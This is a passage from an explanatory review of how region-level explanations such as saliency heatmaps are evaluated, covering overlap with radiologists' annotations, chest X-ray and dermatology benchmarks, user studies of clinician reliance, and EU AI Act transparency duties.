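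Methods that do well on the same measures can still attribute a model's predictions to very different inputs. The three best methods in the document comparison were occlusion, integrated gradients and a method based on attention. For a model that reads both text and image, Saifullah and colleagues looked at the 10% of features each method ranked highest on one collection of scanned pages. Up to 80% of the attention method's top features came from the image. Occlusion's top features also came mainly from the image, while those of integrated gradients came mainly from the text.

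## Comparing highlighted regions with expert annotations

Insertion and deletion tests require the model and a way to remove regions. Comparing a map with an expert's outline requires neither, so the method of filling in removed regions can't distort the result. This comparison is common in medical imaging, where radiologists can mark the diseased area.

### Three measures and a threshold

If $B$ is the annotated area and $A$ the area that the explanation marks, their intersection over union is

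$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A second measure is the share of the map's attribution that lies inside $B$, which Gong and colleagues used as a training reward. The third, the pointing game, uses only the map's highest point. Its hit rate is the fraction of images where that point falls inside $B$. A random point would fall inside $B$ with probability equal to the fraction of the image that $B$ covers, so large findings are easier to hit.

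A heatmap has no edges, so calculating its IoU requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. Suppose an X-ray is divided into 100 cells and a radiologist outlines 12 of them. A broad heatmap gives 0.9 to four cells inside the outline, 0.6 to six inside and four outside, and 0.3 to the remaining two inside and to 24 outside. A compact heatmap gives 0.7 to nine cells inside the outline and 0.9 to three cells just outside it. Both heatmaps give zero to all other cells.

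| Measure | Broad map | Compact map |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| IoU, threshold 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Highest point inside | Yes | No |
| Share inside | 45% | 70% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the broad map marks 14 cells, ten of them inside the outline. The marked area and the outline together cover 14 + 12 − 10 = 16 cells, so the IoU is 10/16, or 0.63. At 0.2 the map marks 40 cells and its IoU halves, although the map itself is unchanged. The broad map scores higher at two thresholds and in the pointing game, while the compact map scores higher at the third threshold and on the share inside the outline.

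Some researchers mark a fixed fraction of the image instead. *PSF-Med* (2026), which examines how rewording a question affects medical vision-language models, marks the 10% of the image with the highest attention. It reports coverage, the fraction of the annotation that is marked, and precision, the fraction of the marked area that lies in the annotation. A nodule that fills 1% of the X-ray therefore limits precision to 10%, even if the marked area is perfectly placed, and an enlarged heart that fills 20% limits coverage to 50%.

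A second threshold often sets how much overlap counts as a success. *ChestX-ray8* (2017), an early X-ray benchmark, turned each heatmap into one to three boxes and reported accuracy at IoU cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7. In the example, the broad map's best result would count as a success at 0.6 but a failure at 0.7. *XBench* (2025), a comparison of seven models that match X-rays with text, reports the Dice score alongside IoU and the pointing game. But for a single image, Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it ranks any two maps in the same order as IoU.

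### What overlap is evidence of

A radiologist's outline marks the finding, which may not be the evidence the model uses. High overlap between the outline and the highlighted region therefore supports the explanation's faithfulness only if the model is known to use the outlined area. Low overlap is also ambiguous, because either the explanation is poor or the model relies on something outside the outline. A developer who assumes the explanation is poor will look for a better explanation method, when the model itself may need fixing.

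A planted cue can separate the two cases. Suppose developers stamp a small letter in the corner of every pneumonia X-ray in a training set and train a classifier on it. The classifier could still have learned to recognise pneumonia itself, so they need to check that it uses the letter. If the predicted probability of pneumonia falls from 0.95 to 0.10 when they remove the letter from a pneumonia X-ray, and rises to 0.93 when they add it to a healthy one, the classifier is using the letter. They have the original X-ray without the letter, so they don't have to invent pixels to replace it.

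The developers can now measure how much a map overlaps the letter as well as the diseased lung. A map that marks the letter is a good explanation of a bad classifier, but it would fail the usual comparison with radiologists' annotations. A map that marks the lung would pass, even though it misidentifies the main reason for the output.

Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME with backdoor patterns, which are planted cues of this kind, and ordinary LIME's regions overlapped with them only partly. The patterns were known to force the classifier's answer, so most of the missing overlap must be due to the explanation rather than the classifier. Some of it may come from superpixels that don't fit the pattern's shape, an error that the pointing game would penalize less than an overlap score does.

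Planted cues have limits too. A small, sharp-edged letter planted in an image is easier to locate than a faint change in lung texture, so a method that finds the letter may still miss real evidence. The classifier may also use both the letter and the lungs, in which case nobody knows exactly how much attribution the letter should get.

### The chest X-ray benchmark of 2022

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines for ten findings, from fluid around the lungs to implanted devices. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, they tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on three types of convolutional network. For each combination of method and network type, they trained 30 networks and used them together. They measured IoU and hit rate on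 a held-out part of CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays.

Radiologists also marked the same X-rays for comparison with the reference outlines. This human benchmark matters because no map can be expected to match an outline that other experts would have drawn differently. Grad-CAM generally located findings best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It located findings better when the classifier was more confident.

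The gap persisted in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), which used 520 CheXpert findings with a radiologist benchmark. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer. The point that radiologists marked as most representative fell inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

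The averages hide large differences between findings. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 96.4% for an enlarged heart on X-rays from the hospital where it had been trained, but 5.3% for thickening of the lining around the lungs on a Vietnamese collection. The heart is large and nearly always in the same place, so a fixed point in the middle of the chest would probably also score well for an enlarged heart.

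Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found a similar pattern when they asked multimodal language models to locate findings on X-rays from the same benchmark. GPT-5 was right in 49.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 39.1% and MedGemma in 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for a convolutional network and 80.1% for radiologists. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position and poorly on those that can occur in many places. These results show how well the models can locate findings when asked, but not what led them to a diagnosis.

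### Checking the annotated area against the model

Researchers can resolve some of the ambiguity by measuring how much a model's answer depends on the annotated area. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with vision-language models and boxes drawn by radiologists. They greyed out one small patch of the X-ray at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map with the model's attention map.

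| Model | Share of attention inside the box | Share of occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, fully fine-tuned | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 6.6% | 0.5% |

MedGemma's attention map understated how much its answer depended on the area inside the radiologists' box, which partly explains the map's low overlap with the box. But more than 80% of the occlusion effect lay outside the box, so the model also relied heavily on other areas. Qwen3-VL's attention map overstated the model's dependence on the box. It had the highest overlap of the four, so judging the maps by overlap alone would have favored it, even though the model's answers depended very little on what was in the box.

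The occlusion maps aren't a perfect standard, since hiding one patch at a time misses evidence that appears in more than one place, and a grey patch can affect the answer by itself. How much a model depends on the annotated area can also vary between image collections. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered either the radiologists' box or a random area of the same size, then asked CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, about the finding. Covering the box had a clearly larger effect than covering the random area on the Vietnamese collection, but not on a Spanish one. Evidence that a model uses the annotated area therefore applies only to images like those in the test.

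The same paper shows why overlap scores need a baseline. MedGemma's attention had a coverage score of 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes, lower than for the same boxes moved to one side (0.042) or for boxes placed far away (0.052).

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two X-ray classifiers and argue that their success shows the fault lies in the vision-language models' heatmaps rather than in the measures. Results on a second set of annotations weaken this argument. Grad-CAM for one of these classifiers had a hit rate of 37.5% and placed 20.9% of its attribution inside the outline, compared with 42.9% and 21.4% for the attention of the fully fine-tuned MedGemma. The classifier's maps beat randomly shuffled maps on every measure, but so did some of MedGemma's.

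### Knowing where a disease usually is

A model can also get a high overlap score by marking where a disease usually occurs. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested this in a study accepted for MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical imaging. They compared radiologists' annotations with heatmaps from three medical vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5) and a general one (LLaVA-1.5).

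According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian report on the study, the researchers used three public datasets and an additional sample of patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2 had the highest overlap, followed by MedGemma. On typical cases, however, the models located the disease no better than simple anatomical templates, which are built from averaged data and mark the same place on every patient's X-ray. The results showed that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were locating the finding in the image only on atypical cases, where it differed clearly from the average.

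A baseline that always highlights the usual location of a finding is more demanding than a random box. Most cases in an ordinary test set are typical, so the average overlap with expert annotations can be high even if a model has only learned that an enlarged heart is in the middle of the image. Reporting the atypical cases separately would show whether the model has learned more than the usual location.

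The researchers also withheld the diagnosis, and the models then located the disease less well. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap illustrates a conclusion the model has already reached, like a box that a detector adds after the answer.

Another, more ordinary explanation for the result is that a model has a harder task when it isn't told which disease to look for, because an X-ray can contain several abnormalities and the model may mark a different one from the radiologist. Giving the model a false diagnosis would help to decide between the two explanations. If the heatmap moved to where that disease usually appears, even though nothing there was abnormal, its position would depend on the diagnosis.

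### Why experts may prefer a wider area

Two radiologists also rated heatmaps for 124 cases in the Hyderabad study. They preferred MedGemma's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the annotations. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may need to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends, so a broader heatmap could be more useful than one that fits tightly around the lesion.

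Some findings can't be judged from the annotated area alone. Radiologists usually assess an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so part of the evidence lies outside the heart's outline. A model that makes the same comparison should produce a map that extends to the ribs, which would lower the map's overlap with an outline of the heart.

Marking too wide an area can greatly reduce IoU. If the 12 annotated cells in the example form a 3 × 4 block, a map that marks the block and a one-cell margin on every side covers 30 cells. Its IoU is 12/30, or 0.40, even though it includes the entire lesion. The pointing game would not penalise this margin as long as the map's highest point stayed inside the annotated block.

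The radiologists' ratings measure plausibility, so their preference for MedGemma's maps doesn't show that those maps are more faithful. With only two raters, the preference may also partly reflect personal taste. The two models' maps probably differed in more than width, so widening MAIRA-2's maps and asking the radiologists to rate them again would test whether they preferred MedGemma's because of the extra area.

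Experts also disagree about where a finding begins and ends. If two radiologists each draw a block of 3 × 4 cells and one block is shifted lengthwise by one cell, the blocks share 9 of the 15 cells they cover together, giving an IoU of 0.60. For blocks of 6 × 8 cells, the same shift gives 0.78. The same error in position therefore lowers IoU more for a small finding, which may explain some of the difficulty that Saporta and colleagues found with small findings.

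Radiologists don't agree perfectly even on the more lenient tests. Their points missed the reference outline for 11.2% of the 520 CheXpert findings, and Gosai and colleagues report that radiologists got 19.9% of locations wrong. The rates presumably differ because the two studies selected or averaged the findings differently. A hit rate of 57.5% on the CheXpert findings is therefore about 31 points below the radiologists' 88.8%, which is a fairer comparison than a perfect score.

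## What people learn from region-level explanations

Two radiologists in the Hyderabad study preferred MedGemma's heatmaps, but their ratings of the pictures don't show whether the heatmaps would have helped them read an X-ray. User studies of explanations measure at least four outcomes: whether people like the explanation, and whether it helps them predict the model's output for a new image, notice when the model is wrong, or make better decisions of their own. An explanation can succeed on one of these and fail on another. For example, people might like a neat outline around a dog but be unable to tell whether the classifier would still output "Labrador" if the head were hidden.

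### Which explanations people prefer

To test DSEG-LIME, the version of LIME that uses SAM's object masks, Knab and colleagues had 87 people rank five explanations for each of 20 photographs. They recruited 59 online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 28 from around their research group. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16 out of 5, while LIME with older segmenters averaged between 1.99 (quickshift) and 3.25 (Felzenszwalb). DSEG-LIME came first in 60% of the 1,740 rankings.

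The averages come from rankings rather than ratings. Each person used each number from 1 to 5 once per photograph, so the five averages always add up to 15, however good or bad the explanations are. DSEG-LIME's average of 4.16 shows that people usually preferred it to the other four, but it doesn't show that they found it good.

Rashid and colleagues ran a smaller study of ShapBPT, their method that splits a tree of regions. Twenty graduate students with some training in machine learning ranked four unlabelled maps for each of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP with rectangular regions in 6%. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The students said they preferred ShapBPT's maps because the maps were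 crisp and had little noise.

Neither study tested whether anyone understood the model better. The participants already knew the model's prediction and didn't have to predict or check anything. Knab and colleagues asked which pictures "best explain the concept", and a clean cut-out of the dog is a sensible answer even if the classifier relied on the guitar. A hand-drawn outline of the object, made without the classifier, would have been a useful control. If people had ranked it first, the study would mainly have measured how well the regions show the object.

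Surveys of clinicians have a similar limit, because more trust is only an improvement if the trust is warranted. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review from 2024, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, one was unclear, and two found little or no effect. In one of the seven, about 70% of pathologists agreed that highlighted areas had increased their trust.

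Convenience also affects what people prefer. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried simulated tools for judging how far a cancer has spread. They were more willing to adopt a tool with any kind of explanation than one without, but many felt that the deeper explanations weren't worth the effort to interpret. They praised a less informative kind because it fit easily into their work.

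### Predicting the model's output

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) applied this test to 1,150 online participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied images with the classifier's outputs, and all but a control group also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for new images. Any difference between the groups shows what the maps had taught people.

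How much the maps helped depended on what there was to learn. They helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and of one that identified leaves, which untrained people find hard. But none of the methods helped people predict when an ImageNet classifier would confuse two similar animals. Its correct and incorrect outputs probably both depended on the animal, so people couldn't predict the label from knowing that the evidence was on the animal.

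Scores on automatic faithfulness tests also poorly predicted which methods helped people, so a better deletion score alone is no reason to expect users will understand more. This doesn't make the tests useless, since a faithful map can still be hard to learn from.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people can use explanations to decide whether to believe a prediction. The study had nearly 1,000 participants and covered four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM and the matched patches of ProtoPNet. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right about 40% of the time, compared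 with 25% for guessing.

The 60% figure doesn't show how much of the misplaced belief came from the explanations, because people may also accept a wrong prediction without an explanation. The second task is more informative because people should have done much better than 40% if explanations for right and wrong classes looked clearly different.

In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a classifier's labels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people similar training images. On dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people who saw the maps were less accurate than the AI alone. A map that marks a dog's head doesn't help someone who can't tell the breeds apart by their heads.

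A study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants tested whether explanations help clinicians spot incorrect reasoning by an AI model. According to Michigan Engineering, the clinicians saw X-rays and case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, along with the model's rating of three possible causes. Half also received explanations.

Jabbour and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians were right in 73.0% of cases without AI. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Their predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps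 may have prevented a small part of the damage or none of it.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who have to judge a vision-language model's answer without seeing the image, as blind users do. The explanations were sentences, not image regions. In one example, the model wrongly answered "noon" and cited a clock and the shadows, but didn't give the time on the clock.

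He and his colleagues scored each explanation in two ways. Visual fidelity is the fraction of its claims about the image that a second model confirms. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. In the example, the second model confirmed half the claims, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, which gave a contrastiveness of 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a warning that the answer may be wrong.

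Showing participants this combined score made them 11.1 percentage points more accurate at judging the model's answers and 15.4 points less likely to believe wrong ones. So people can judge explanations better when something else has checked them against the image. The scores worked less well on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs, where GPT-4o's wrong answers got slightly higher combined scores than its right ones, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sighted user could make some of these checks by looking at a marked region, but the study didn't test that.

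### Diagnosing with a heatmap

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison of heatmaps with predictions alone. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one part, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin marks showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The AI was always right about ten and wrong about two.

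The researchers assigned each participant to one kind of help. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a vision-language model. The table shows how accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points:

| Help shown | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
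| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People gained only 0.7 points more with a heatmap than with the prediction alone, and the confidence intervals for the two gains overlapped almost completely. People with heatmaps followed the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if the heatmap made the prediction a little more persuasive without helping anyone check it.

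Each average gain also depends on how often the AI was right. With an accuracy of $a$, the expected gain with heatmaps is

$$9.5a - 15.3(1-a)$$

if people respond in the same way as in the experiment. At the experiment's accuracy of 83.3%, this gives about 5.4 points, close to the measured 5.5. At 70% it gives about 2 points, and below about 62% the help would do more harm than good. In practice, people might also trust a worse system less once they had seen it fail.

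Although the losses in the last column are larger than the gains, people didn't necessarily follow wrong advice more readily than right advice. Without AI, participants were right 69.7% of the time. If that rate held for both kinds of photograph, correct advice could raise accuracy by at most about 30 points, while wrong advice could lower it by about 70. The heatmap group would then have made about a third of the possible gain and a fifth of the possible loss.

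Across all kinds of help, people scored 75.8% with AI, while the AI alone scored 83.3%. They would have done better on average by copying the AI's answers, but they would also have copied all its mistakes on the photographs.

In the other part of the study, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions, a much harder task than the lay participants had. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised that by 21.5 points. The physicians benefited most from the prediction alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that written explanations helped them least. They were better than the lay participants at rejecting wrong AI advice, but the two groups did different tasks, so training may not explain the whole difference.

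Both groups did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. This supports a workflow that other researchers have proposed for radiology, in which the reader first records an unaided judgment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports those researchers' argument that over-reliance may have contributed to the failure of an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms.

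### Annotations on brain scans

Readers can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers. Each read 50 head CT scans for bleeding in the skull under three conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same trial, since the design and number of participants match.

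Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading alone (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). With such advice, a reader who is right on 80% of scans unaided would be right on about 88%. This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations and excludes cases where the advice was wrong, so it doesn't measure the benefit of highlighting a region.

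The better evidence for the annotations comes from Gaube and colleagues, who found that readers rejected fewer correct predictions when the scans were annotated, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed. An annotation can reduce this under-reliance without being a faithful explanation. If it marks a real bleed, the reader can see the bleed even if the model used a different part of the scan.

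Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance in the trial. This is partly due to the design, which gave readers four chances to reject correct advice for every chance to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate system, over-reliance could do more harm. But other studies also find that professionals often ignore good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals gained only 2 percentage points on average from AI, and ignoring the advice was the more common problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

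Marked regions may also make readers report more abnormalities that aren't there. Novak (2026) describes a study of qER, a commercial tool that shows head CT slices with an overlay marking the suspected abnormality. Thirty readers interpreted 150 scans with and without the tool. With it, they found 89.7% of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8%, but correctly cleared 78.9% of normal scans, down from 84.5%. Nobody read the scans with the tool's findings but without the overlay, so the study can't show whether the findings or the overlay caused the change.

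Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in an ultrasound experiment, reported in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus with a prototype-based model, a relative of ProtoPNet. Adding explanations to the model's predictions did not significantly improve the estimates further, and some sonographers did worse with the explanations. The sonographers became more confident, but their trust and reliance didn't change significantly. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

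Experience may explain some of the variation between studies. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found a benefit for physicians who weren't specialists in the task. These physicians know enough to recognise an abnormality when someone points to it, but may not find it unaided. Lay people judging skin marks may not recognise an abnormality even when someone points to it.

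### Do regions make a model more transparent?

Supporters of region-level explanations argue that they expose shortcuts, and the original LIME study provides some of the clearest evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from their husky and wolf classifier, including one misclassified husky and one misclassified wolf. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, but an increase that large probably came mostly from the explanations.

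The clinicians with biased X-ray models also had heatmaps but gained little from them, perhaps because the tasks differed. The students saw several explanations of the same classifier, and the researchers asked them how it worked, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients. A shortcut such as snow is also easy to see and obviously irrelevant, whereas a heatmap on the bones or soft tissue of an X-ray may seem harmless. These results support using regions to audit a model before release more than they support relying on busy users to catch its faults.

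A second argument is that a marked region lets someone contest a result. If a system reports a bleed and marks a spot, a radiologist can look at the spot and disagree. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when checking them was as hard as doing the task. This suggests that a mark should help more on a CT scan, where looking at one spot is easier than searching the whole scan, than on a mole, where checking whether the marked half is cancerous is nearly as hard as judging the whole mole. A region also doesn't help with a missed finding, because there is no mark to check.

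The main objection to regions is that they show where the evidence is, but not what the model detected there or why it matters. For example, many of Rodrigues and colleagues' volunteers noticed that the cat classifier focused on the wrong place but didn't identify the cushions.

*CRAFT* (Fel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that shows which visual concepts a classifier uses as well as where they occur. The method improved on earlier ones in two of the three prediction tasks from Colin and colleagues. Heatmaps therefore seem to be weak partly because they don't show which concepts the classifier uses. But more information doesn't necessarily make people more critical. The written explanations in the skin study named features such as asymmetry, and they led lay people to make the most errors when the AI was wrong.

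The evidence that region-level explanations fail to lower trust in wrong answers is stronger than the evidence for critics' further claim that they raise it. When the AI was wrong about a skin mark, lay people's accuracy fell only 0.7 points more with heatmaps than with predictions alone, and the clinicians with biased models did no worse with heatmaps than without. The *HIVE* participants believed many wrong predictions that came with explanations, but most of the harm in the diagnostic studies came from the prediction itself.

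### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets several duties for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe any explanation technique. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the system and who know that they may rely on it too much. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, but not most diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.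 A highlighted region could help to meet Article 13 if the provider also explained what the highlighting means and how reliable it is. It couldn't satisfy Article 86 alone, because it doesn't show how the organisation used the output or what else it considered. The user studies don't suggest that a heatmap alone would prevent the over-reliance described in Article 14.
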